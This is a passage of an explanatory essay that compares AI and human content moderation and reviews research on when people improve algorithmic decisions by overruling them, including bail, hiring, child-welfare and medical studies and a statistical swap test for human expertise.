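### A news site's AI, its moderators and its readers

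*Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared decisions by software, professionals and users on the same ten comments from the news site AOL. Two comments each involved violence, doxxing (exposing someone's private details), hate speech, sexual content and personal attacks. OpenWeb, which runs the comment system, supplied its AI's decisions and its paid moderators' final rulings. It also surveyed 863 registered users, who saw each comment without its thread and chose whether to keep it.

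The AI let seven of the ten comments through, and the moderators approved five. They agreed on six, little more than the five expected on average if each had approved the same number at random. They agreed on both violent comments and both personal attacks, and disagreed on both hate-speech comments. The AI was more lenient in three of the four disagreements. In the other, it held back a hate-speech comment that the moderators approved.

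Users chose to publish 66% of the time. Their decisions matched the AI's 65% of the time and the moderators' 54% of the time, and 523 of the 863 users agreed more often with the AI than with the moderators. However, much of the agreement between users and the AI is because both were lenient. Given how often each chose to publish, they would agree 56% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa was only 0.19 for users and the AI, and 0.09 for users and moderators.

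Ten comments are too few to show how the AI and the moderators differ in general. The AI's decision also wasn't final. When it let a comment through, the comment went live and a moderator checked it afterwards, so the AI had more room to be lenient than the moderator did.

The users' reasons are more informative about ambiguity. In 35% of their decisions to publish, they accepted that the comment was toxic but didn't think it was bad enough to remove. They cited missing context in only 1.5%. These users mostly agreed with the moderators that something was wrong with such comments but disagreed about how much a site should tolerate, and a more capable model wouldn't settle that disagreement.

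### Meta's figures and its employees' account

Meta has made the most direct claim that AI now moderates better than people. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta told the Guardian in November 2026 that, in its latest tests, its new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. A Financial Times report had given the same two figures earlier that year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, so either the newer tests gave identical results or Meta was repeating the old ones.

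Employees told the Guardian, however, that the systems often missed nuance, especially outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. Some teams had shrunk by half, and users found it harder to get a mistake corrected. One employee said human reviewers were "kind of essential" for nuanced decisions. An insider quoted by the Financial Times also complained that the models removed or hid harmless posts.

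These employees see failures that a company average can hide, but they can't say how common the failures are. They also have reasons to dislike the change, since their colleagues are losing their jobs. Meta has a financial reason to favour it, as the company expected to save billions of dollars a year, according to the Financial Times, though Meta disputes that cost is the motive. TikTok also announced cuts to its British moderation staff in 2025 as it shifted more of the work to AI, but staff cuts aren't evidence that AI moderation is accurate at either company.

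Meta and its employees could both be right. The figures below are invented, but they produce exactly the 13% improvement that Meta reports.

| Posts | Number | Reviewers' mistakes | AI's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,500 | 380 | 285 |
| Ambiguous | 500 | 120 | 150 |
| **All** | **10,000** | **500** | **435** |

Here the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 25% more on the ambiguous posts. An employee who deals mainly with complaints about jokes and slang would see the system getting worse while the company's average improved. The AI could instead do even better on ambiguous posts than on clear ones, and only separate results for the two kinds of post would show which is true.

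Meta's statement gives no such breakdown. It also leaves out how many posts the company tested, in which languages and on which rules. It doesn't give the reviewers' error rate, so a reader can't tell whether the 13% amounts to one fewer mistake per hundred posts or one per thousand. It doesn't identify the reviewers either, and a system that makes fewer mistakes than contractors who have 19 seconds per post might still make more than an in-house team that has five minutes and the whole thread.

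If the experienced reviewers with whom Meta compares its AI also supplied the test's correct answers, the test measures how well the AI predicts their reading of the rules, not whether the AI or the reviewers understood what each user meant. The Decoder reports that Meta trained the models on past decisions by human reviewers, so the models may also have learned mistakes that those reviewers had in common.

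The examples in Meta's March 2026 announcement come from areas where cues are strong. The company said that an early system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and that another found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. A third detected an account takeover from the combination of a login in a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which looked harmless to a person reviewing the account. None of the examples concerned satire, harassment or words that are acceptable from one group but not from another.

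### Where moderators still have an advantage

When a case is ambiguous because a fact is missing, the advantage depends on where the fact can be found. In Meta's stolen account example, the machine did better because it could combine evidence from the account's records. For the football fan's "you're dead when I see you", the evidence may be in last week's conversation or known only to the fan. A moderator who knows the two fans, or asks them, can find out more. A platform could give a model the old conversation and let it ask questions, but the models in the Reddit and Bluesky studies couldn't ask any.

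Models also have trouble recognising that a fact is missing. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) tested this with 2,166 image-and-text cases from high-risk areas of platform policy. The models could often identify relevant evidence, but they were much weaker at judging whether it was enough for a decision, and at changing the decision once they received the missing context. Giving them explicit rules or prompting them to reason didn't reliably help. This matters wherever a platform relies on the AI to pass doubtful cases to a person, because the AI must first recognise which cases are doubtful.

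Moderators don't always notice it either. The moderator in India who removed every highlighted word had stopped looking for doubtful cases. Moderators therefore have an advantage over AI systems on missing facts only when they have time, access to the thread and some knowledge of the community, and many paid moderators have none of these.

One strength of models is that they apply unclear rules consistently. Majumdar and colleagues found that 95% to 96% of a model's verdicts stayed the same when they made its instructions more or less detailed. But different models can interpret the same rule differently. Google's open model Gemma 4 classified some posts as rude that Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 classified as acceptable. When two of the researchers reviewed these disagreements, they preferred the same decision only 40% of the time. Nobody can say whether people or models judge such posts better until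 someone with authority over the rule decides what it means. Meanwhile, a platform that uses a single model will apply that model's interpretation to everyone.

When values conflict, a system can also interpret a post correctly and still remove it. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested moderation models on slurs that members of the targeted group had reclaimed, like the greeting between gay friends. One model, WildGuard, correctly identified none of the reclaimed uses. Others identified them with reasonable accuracy but still tended to treat them as hateful or toxic.

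Some of this may be a weakness of specialised safety models, which are trained on a fixed list of harms. On the random Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues found that one such model, Llama Guard, had an F1 of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from. Llama Guard improved when it was given Bluesky's policy but still scored lower than the general model. So the slur results don't show that the best general models would fail in the same way.

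A moderator would not necessarily do better either. The Phoenix moderator who left up the sentence about sterilising autistic people understood it and followed the policy anyway. If a platform's rule bans a slur whoever uses it, a conscientious person and a good model will both remove the friendly greeting. People have an advantage here only if the platform lets them make an exception or tell someone that the rule is producing the wrong result.

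The gap between the claims and the public evidence is widest for language. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. That describes coverage, not how well the systems understand each language. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists better moderation in less widely used languages among the possible benefits of language models, but also warns that the models struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded speech. The Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, has had confidential access to the new system, but in October 2026 it was still asking for research on how such models perform in less widely used languages.

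Human review in these languages is often weak too. A model that correctly interprets most of a Hungarian joke is better than a reviewer who can't read Hungarian, even if a Hungarian volunteer in the same forum would interpret it better than either.

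## Do people improve an automated decision when they check or overrule it?

A platform can let software decide and have a moderator check the result. This should combine the strengths of both, but whether it does depends on the moderator's overrides, the decisions that depart from the software's recommendation. Frequent overrides may add more errors than they remove, though a moderator who never overrides the software cannot improve its verdicts.

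### The broken leg

The classic argument for overrides comes from Paul Meehl, even though his 1954 book favoured formulas. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would overrule the formula. Its designers left out broken legs because hardly any occurred in their data, but in this case the broken leg outweighs all the factors they included.

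The broken leg is an example of side information, relevant information that a person uses but the algorithm's inputs do not contain. A moderator has side information about "you're dead when I see you" if she knows that the two football fans are brothers.

Meehl's example is unusually strong. Anyone can see the plaster cast, and a man in a cast almost certainly stays at home. Most of the reasons that make a reviewer want to overrule a machine are weaker than that, and how strong they need to be depends on how good the machine is. Overruling a yes-or-no decision helps only if the decision is more likely to be wrong than right. If software decides 90% of posts correctly, it makes nine right decisions for every wrong one. A warning sign then justifies an override only if it is more than nine times as common among the wrong decisions as among the right ones. In general:

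(share of wrong decisions with the sign) / (share of right decisions with the sign) > accuracy / (1 − accuracy)

This treats wrongly removing a post and wrongly keeping one as equally bad. If missing a real threat is much worse than deleting a joke, weaker evidence can justify removing a post, but approving one requires stronger evidence.

Suppose the software gets 100 of 1,000 posts wrong. One moderator overrules it whenever she senses a mistake, which happens with 80 of the 100 wrong decisions and 135 of the 900 correct ones. She fixes 80 errors and makes 135 new ones, so the total rises from 100 to 155. A more reluctant colleague overrules 30 of the wrong decisions and 9 of the correct ones, so the total falls to 79. Now suppose a new version of the software gets only 20 posts wrong, and the colleague overrules the same proportions of wrong and correct decisions as before. He will fix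 6 errors and make about 10, so the total will rise from 20 to about 24.

People tend to see too many exceptions, or "broken legs". Almost every case has something odd about it, and a reviewer seldom knows how often the same oddity turns up in cases that the software decided correctly. Reviewers also count some facts twice, as when a moderator marks a user down for an earlier ban that is already included in the software's score. A good story about why a case is different also makes them too confident, as Kahneman described. Clinicians did better than formulas in only 8 of 136 comparisons, even though they usually had more information, which suggests that they weren't reliable at recognising real exceptions.

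### Judging the judges when outcomes are missing

None of this shows how often real overrides are mistaken. To measure that, researchers need to know what happened after each override and what would have happened without it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) estimates both for bail judges in a large American city.

A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. In this city, the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. An algorithm adds up points for facts such as age, previous convictions and pending charges, and recommends release or detention. The judge reads the recommendation in a report that also contains facts the algorithm doesn't use, such as a detailed description of the charge, the defendant's address and signs of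 mental illness. Judges generally decide from this report, before a video hearing that usually lasts under five minutes.

Angelova and colleagues had data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. This makes it hard to compare the judges with the algorithm, which would have released some of them. The problem is called selective labels, because the data include outcomes only for cases that were decided a certain way. Moderation has the same problem, since nobody can observe what would have happened if a removed post had stayed up.

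The researchers got around this problem by comparing judges. The court's rota assigned defendants to judges more or less at random, so over time every judge saw a similar mix of people. But some judges released just over 70% of them and others more than 95%. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and drew a straight line through the points. At a release rate of 100%, the line was at 14.7%, which is an estimate of the misconduct rate if judges released everyone. The researchers then repeated this for only the defendants below a given risk score, to estimate the misconduct rate if the algorithm released exactly those people.

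They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Judges may override an algorithm simply because they are more lenient than its designers, and this comparison keeps that leniency from affecting the result. A judge who released more people but ranked their risks as the algorithm did would perform as well as the algorithm, so a judge could do better or worse only by disagreeing about who was risky.

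About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rate. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, but that figure is rough, with a standard error of 14 points.

These estimates depend on the straight line, but other ways of extending the data gave similar answers. Even with the method that relied on the line least, at least 87% of the judges did worse. The estimates also depend on the judges having a single goal. A judge may have a humane reason for freeing a defendant with small children at home, but the law there doesn't recognise that reason, and the study counts the release against the judge if the defendant then misses court. The researchers checked whether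 other goals explained the result, for example by analysing defendants of different races and ages separately, and found the same pattern. Moderators have no agreed goal in cases where people's values conflict, so anyone running this test on those cases would first have to choose one.

Results for individual judges were too noisy to say reliably which ones beat the algorithm. But the differences between judges weren't just luck, because their performance in the first half of their cases correlated at 0.64 with their performance in the second half, after allowing for statistical noise. In a similar check on Kahneman's investment advisers, the average correlation was 0.01.

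### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants with similar scores. They didn't have more years of experience, and they didn't differ noticeably in gender, race or politics. The only characteristic that predicted performance was a background in law enforcement. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

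Both groups also responded similarly to the facts the algorithm used, but they used the rest of the report differently. The weaker judges were less inclined than the better ones to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted risk well. They were more inclined to release defendants whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to others, even though these factors did predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges said they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones said they gave more to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail.

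The weaker judges also overreacted to events. After they heard the case of someone accused of committing a serious violent crime while out on bail, their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, even though one such case is almost no evidence about the next defendant. The better judges' release rates hardly changed. The FanBase moderators who became more willing to close chat rooms after extremists had planned an attack in one may have overreacted too, but this is less clear because the attack did show something about how people were using the platform.

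The researchers also modelled the decisions of the better and weaker judges from the facts the algorithm used, much as Goldberg had modelled his psychologists. The better judges did better than their own model, which few of Goldberg's psychologists did, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that the better judges were using useful information beyond those facts, while the weaker ones were mostly adding noise.

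The better judges may also have reduced misconduct by changing what defendants did, not just by predicting it. They were about 9 percentage points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to order supervision, which may have kept some defendants out of trouble. The weaker judges relied more on money bail. Moderators have a similar option when a platform lets them warn users or ask what they meant, instead of only keeping or deleting the post.

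### Managers who hired against the test

Hiring managers also overrule formulas, and their outcomes are easier to measure. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that gave applicants for low-skilled service jobs an online test that rated them green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred. The researchers measured how long each worker stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms because half the workers left within about 99 days and the first weeks were paid training.

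With the test, managers hired workers who stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it. Hoffman and colleagues then looked at exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while passing over a green one. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made, and some made many more than others.

Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations had workers who left sooner. Workers hired by a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher than another's at the same location stayed 6% to 7% less time, a modest difference. This is the opposite of what we would expect if managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed. The result is an average across managers, so some exceptions may have been excellent.

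The records didn't show job offers, so a manager might have hired a yellow applicant only after every green applicant had declined. But the pattern remained when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies. They also looked at higher-rated applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Compared with the reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed 14% longer and passed-over yellows 12% longer. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, and that estimate was too imprecise to mean much. Selective labels limit this comparison too, because nobody knows how long the applicants who were never hired would have stayed.

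Managers might have been choosing people who would leave the job sooner but work harder. The researchers had output per hour for about a quarter of the workers, and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions got more productive staff. But the figures were noisy and couldn't rule out a small benefit.

These managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to discover that an exception had been a mistake. Moderators are in a similar position when nobody tells them what happened to a post they restored. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's impression could be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks. That caution also applies to moderation, since understanding an in-joke may require more knowledge than predicting who will stay in a call-centre job.

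### When the score itself is wrong

Bail judges and hiring managers were overruling tools that worked as designed. A fault in a tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows what people can do when a tool malfunctions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines the county's child-welfare hotline, whose staff decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score each case from 1 to 20. It flags the cases with the highest predicted risk that a child will be removed from home, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close those without investigating.

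A glitch sometimes made the database return zero instead of the real count, for example of a family's earlier contacts with the welfare system, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers later recalculated the scores. Their data covered 11,802 cases from before and after the tool was introduced, and for the later cases they could compare staff decisions with both the score shown and the recalculated one.

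Staff's decisions matched the correct risk scores more closely than the scores shown on screen. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. Even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low, staff were as likely to investigate a dangerous case as when the tool flagged it. They were less consistent at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases the tool had flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all flagged cases. Below the highest band of scores, an inflated score made no clear difference to whether they investigated.

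These workers did much better than the bail judges, but their task was easier in one respect. They only had to notice when a score didn't fit what they knew, not predict better than a working algorithm. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, including facts that the glitch had turned into zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it also helped that the staff had learned the job before the tool existed. New staff who had always worked with a score might not have caught as many mistakes.

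The study also can't show that the staff would have beaten a properly working algorithm, because its main test of a good decision is agreement with the corrected score. Some separate evidence suggests that their judgement was sound. When staff sent a case with an underestimated score of 11 to 15 for investigation, social workers opened a case for the family more than half the time, compared with 15% of the time for other cases in that range. But a social worker's decision to open a case doesn't prove that a child was in danger, and these decisions exist only for families whom somebody visited.

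A moderator is most like the hotline staff when the moderator can see information that the software is missing, such as the rest of a thread. If the review screen also leaves out the thread, the moderator lacks the information needed to correct the software.

### Which partner is better alone?

There are few field studies like these, but many laboratory experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that each tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

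On average, people with AI help did better than people without it (by 0.64). But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (by 0.23). The second comparison is demanding, because an employer often doesn't know in advance whether the person or the machine is better. It still matters, because most people who propose a team expect it to beat both its members.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (effect size 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (effect size 0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two of the three tasks in one study, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for each task.

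| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who overruled the AI introduced about four more errors than they corrected for every 100 hotel reviews, but corrected about 17 more than they introduced for every 100 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This is a hypothesis, but it is consistent with the broken-leg arithmetic, because people who can barely tell a real review from a fake one don't have strong enough evidence to overrule a system that is right 73% of the time.

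Reddit moderators who reverse AutoModerator's keyword filters are probably in a similar position to the bird-watchers. Checking a current language model's decisions on routine posts may be more like the hotel task, if such models now make fewer mistakes than reviewers, as Meta says its own do. On ambiguous posts, the moderator may still judge better than the model, especially when they can read the thread. The same moderator could therefore improve decisions on ambiguous posts while making those on routine posts worse.

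Two popular remedies, showing people how confident the AI was and explaining its answer, made no significant difference in the pooled experiments. In over 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision, so the experiments provide little evidence about other arrangements, such as giving the person and the AI the parts of the task each does best.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers behind these results and found that participants mostly had no chance to learn. A typical experiment had one session of 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the papers gave such feedback in at least some conditions. Human–AI teams tended to do worse than the better partner alone without feedback (−0.17)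 and slightly better with it (0.12), though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers, with an effect of 0.30 when people also got feedback and −0.31 when they didn't. An explanation can make a wrong answer sound convincing, and people who see the right answer afterwards can learn which explanations to distrust. But none of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the better results in studies with feedback may have other causes. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that would settle this.

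If they are right, the poor results partly reflect how researchers have tested teams. The results would still be relevant to many platforms, because moderators who never find out what a user meant work under the same conditions as the participants who did badly.

### Too much trust and too little

People can make a good system worse by overruling it, or fail to correct a bad one by going along with it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, as when the moderator in India removed every word the software highlighted. It can also lead them to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as pilots have done in highly automated cockpits. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias worse, and moderators with 19 seconds per post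 often face both.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested how people respond to wrong advice about social media posts. Their 450 participants went through a simulated feed, looked for illegal posts and chose which provision of German law each one broke. One group got no help, a second got a single AI suggestion with a short reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions and had to choose among them. Everyone with AI help got correct advice on one illegal post and deliberately wrong advice on another.

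When the AI was wrong, people who had seen a single suggestion chose the correct provision less often than people who had seen arguments on both sides. Compared with having no AI, the single suggestion did not improve the reasons people gave for their reports, and sometimes made them worse. People did decide faster with a single suggestion when it was correct. The participants played ordinary users and each judged only two illegal posts, so trained moderators might resist bad advice better. But moderators also have quotas, which would make the faster option tempting.

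People can also distrust an algorithm without good reason, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In one experiment that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, people used admissions data to predict how students would do on an MBA course. Those who had seen an algorithm make mistakes relied on it less, and sometimes preferred a human forecast even when they had clear evidence that the algorithm was more accurate. In related work, people relied on an algorithm more if they could adjust its answers a little, and they accepted some loss of accuracy in return for that control.

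Moderators have a particular reason to distrust the software, because appeals show them an unrepresentative sample of its decisions. A moderator who spends all day reviewing its worst decisions could reasonably conclude that it is unreliable and start overruling it on posts where it is usually right.

Telling moderators to be more or less sceptical will therefore reduce one fault but risk increasing the other. Staff in the Allegheny study avoided both extremes. Their decisions moved closer to the tool's scores after they started using it, but they didn't follow it when their own information strongly suggested a different decision.

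### Who takes the blame?

A recommendation can change a decision without changing what the person believes about the case. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright argues that the results are consistent with recommendations changing the downsides of certain decisions, in addition to providing any information in the prediction.

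One such cost is blame. A judge who releases a defendant on her own initiative has to answer for it if he commits a crime. If an official tool recommended his release, she can point to the tool. She is most exposed to blame if she releases him against the tool's recommendation, because she ignored a warning that is on file. The 30% to 40% figure doesn't separate the effect of blame from that of other costs, such as the trouble of justifying an exception.

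The theoretical paper *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* describes the same mechanism more generally. People may treat a recommendation as the default and be reluctant to depart from it, like a doctor who fears the consequences of not following a recommended procedure. The judges Angelova and colleagues studied also seemed to do this. At the score where the algorithm switched from recommending release to recommending detention, the share of defendants released fell by nearly 14 percentage points. Some of that drop may be due to the score itself, which changed from 5 to 6 in the report at the same point, so Albright's comparison of cases with and without a recommendation is better evidence.

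These effects in marginal cases may not make a large difference overall. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, concludes that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges often override them, and there is little evidence on when those overrides help.

Fear of blame would probably push moderators towards removal. If a moderator restores a post that the software flagged, and a newspaper later reports it as a threat that the platform ignored, the platform can see from its log who restored it. If she upholds the removal of a harmless joke, the worst likely result is one annoyed user. So a low rate of overrides doesn't prove that the software is accurate, because moderators may be agreeing with it to stay safe from blame.

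### Does required oversight protect people?

Governments often allow officials to use an algorithm on the condition that a person checks its decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. It argues that most of the research shows people can't reliably do the checking these policies require.

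Green's second point is that ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it can legitimise a flawed algorithm and shift responsibility for it. Suppose an agency wants to use an algorithm that makes many mistakes. If the agency is required to have a reviewer, it can say that a person makes the final decision instead of defending the algorithm itself. This may satisfy critics even though the reviewer changes very little. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the reviewer, a junior employee who had the least power over the system.

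Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should justify in writing why it should use one at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public should then be able to review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. He doesn't propose removing the reviewers and letting the algorithm decide alone. He was writing mainly about governments, but he notes that much of the analysis applies elsewhere. A platform that answers complaints about its software by saying that people review appeals is open to the same objection if those people have 19 seconds and can't see the thread.

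The best evidence against Green's argument comes from the Allegheny hotline, where the tool was already in official use when it went wrong in a way its designers hadn't foreseen. A justification written beforehand would not have helped a child whose score was too low, but a worker who had heard the call and looked up the records often did. Every system will sometimes fail unexpectedly, which is a reason to keep people who can notice, even if their overrides usually do little good. Berger and colleagues' findings also weaken the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, since most of the experiments behind it never gave participants a chance to learn how.

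But this reply only supports oversight by people who have their own information, relevant experience and the authority to disagree. It doesn't support a rule that any human signature would satisfy, which is Green's main target. Even the hotline staff, who made up for many of the wrong scores, didn't recognise the fault that produced them, as far as the study shows. They could send a family's case for investigation despite a low score, but the database would keep returning zeros for other families until somebody examined the system.

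## How can one test whether a reviewer's intuition adds information?

Reviewers who make an algorithm's decisions worse may still know something that its inputs leave out. For example, a moderator might recognise most of the real jokes in her queue but also mistake other posts for jokes. A platform that looked only at her error rate would conclude that she had nothing to offer. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way to test for such knowledge separately from accuracy.

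### Two experts with the same error

Alur and colleagues begin with a simple model in which an outcome Y has two causes, X and U, plus some chance variation:

Y = X + U + ε₁

In moderation, Y might be how hostile a thread becomes after a certain comment. X would be the part that comes from the comment's wording, which software can measure, and U the part that comes from the history between the two users, which the software doesn't have. The algorithm predicts X, the best it can do without U. The expert knows about both causes but uses them crudely and inconsistently:

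expert's prediction = sign(X) + sign(U) + ε₂

The sign function is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one, so the expert notices the direction of each cause but not its size. The last term is the expert's own noise. When X ranges evenly from −2 to 2, U ranges evenly from −1 to 1 and both noise terms have a standard deviation of 1, the algorithm's mean squared error is 1.33 and the expert's is 2.67. The best linear rescaling of the expert's predictions still leaves an error of 1.92.

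A second expert knows nothing about U and predicts sign(X) + ε₂. Her expected error is also 2.67, because with these numbers a guess of +1 or −1 for U is, on average, exactly as far off as leaving U out. The two experts are equally inaccurate, but only the first can improve the algorithm's prediction. A platform could subtract sign(X) from the first expert's prediction and add a quarter of the remainder to the algorithm's prediction. This would cut the error from 1.33 to about 1.21. With the second expert, the same procedure would only add noise.

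The value of a second opinion therefore depends on how much it overlaps with the first. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same point about advice from an AI to a person, which can be valuable to a novice but almost useless to an expert who already has the information in it.

### The swap test

The test tries to reject a null hypothesis, which is that the expert adds nothing. In words, once we know X, the expert's verdict tells us nothing more about the outcome. In symbols:

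H₀: Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

Ŷ is the expert's verdict, ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". X now stands for everything the algorithm receives, which may be a long list of facts. This standard is stricter than the lens model's C, because a reviewer can raise C just by combining the recorded cues in a way that a linear formula can't. To refute H₀, she needs some information from outside X, however well she combines the cues.

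The procedure has four steps.

1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical or nearly so.
2. Count the expert's errors.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two verdicts, so that each case gets the verdict meant for the other. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, and work out how often the shuffled verdicts did at least as well as the real ones, breaking ties at random.

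The resulting share is approximately the p-value, the probability that the expert would have done so well if H₀ were true. An expert who relied only on X had no basis for treating the two cases in a pair differently. If her verdicts differed anyway, the difference was noise and could just as easily have been reversed, so swapping the verdicts should not add errors on average. If swapping nearly always adds errors, she was distinguishing between cases that X can't separate.

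The procedure suits intuitive judgements well because it doesn't require a model of how the expert thinks or an explanation from her. But one can't tell from a positive result which cue she used.

### Ten pairs of posts

Imagine that a platform picks ten pairs of posts from its queue. Its software gave both posts in each pair the same score, but a later investigation found that only one of them broke the rules. A moderator had already judged all 20 posts without knowing about the pairs. She happened to flag exactly one post in each pair, and in nine of the ten pairs it was the one that broke the rules.

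The score doesn't help the moderator choose between two posts that share it. If she had nothing else to go on, each pair was a coin toss, and the ten pairs could have come out in 1,024 equally likely ways. She gets all ten right in one of these and exactly nine right in ten of them. The probability of nine or more is therefore 11/1,024, or about 1.1%, so nine right is good evidence that she had information that wasn't in the score. Eight right would be weaker evidence, since the probability of eight or more is about 5.5%.

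A pair of posts counts as evidence only if the moderator flagged just one of them and just one of them broke the rules. In any other pair, swapping her verdicts changes nothing. Most real pairs don't meet both conditions, so a platform might have to match hundreds of pairs to find ten useful ones.

A small test will also often miss real skill. A moderator who picks the right post 75% of the time has about a 24% chance of getting nine or more pairs right out of ten. In simulations by Alur and colleagues, it took 25 useful pairs to have about an 80% chance of detecting someone this good, and 150 for someone who was right 60% of the time. A failed test on ten pairs is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a moderator.

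A pass is also limited evidence because the platform matched the posts by score. Two posts can both score 0.70 and have no words in common, so the moderator may have read them better than this software did. To show that she knew something no algorithm could get from the same inputs, the platform would have to match the posts by their inputs instead.

### Patients with the same nine facts

Alur and colleagues used doctors' records to make that stricter match for 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A doctor had to admit each patient or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard measure of risk, is based on nine facts about the patient, including blood pressure, haemoglobin and liver disease. The researchers counted admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding,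 died within 30 days, or came back with bleeding within 30 days of being sent home.

The doctors were less accurate than a simple rule based on the score. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% of all patients turned out to need it, and they were right 55% of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 2 would have been right 66% of the time. It would have admitted 97% of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99% for the doctors.

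The researchers then matched 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. Swapping the doctors' decisions made no difference to the number of errors in 956 pairs, added errors in 42, and removed them in only 2. Chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided less than once in ten billion attempts, so the doctors must have been using something beyond the nine facts. It may have been whether the patient took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. Doctors can ask patients about this, but the score leaves it out and the patient's record may too.

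The result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it rests on 44 pairs out of 1,000, partly because the doctors admitted nearly everyone. The doctors' decisions may also have affected the outcomes. Only admitted patients could receive urgent treatment in hospital, so admitting a patient could help lead to the treatment that later counted as justifying the admission. The hospitals reduced this problem by having a specialist, not the emergency doctor, decide on the treatment, and the researchers reduced it further by counting readmissions, but these steps don't remove it completely.

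### X-rays that eight algorithms couldn't separate

Exact matches are rare outside short lists of facts. No two X-rays are identical, and neither are two posts of any length. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore look for groups of cases that algorithms can't tell apart, even if the cases themselves differ. They call a group S indistinguishable if every algorithm f in some chosen set satisfies

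|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

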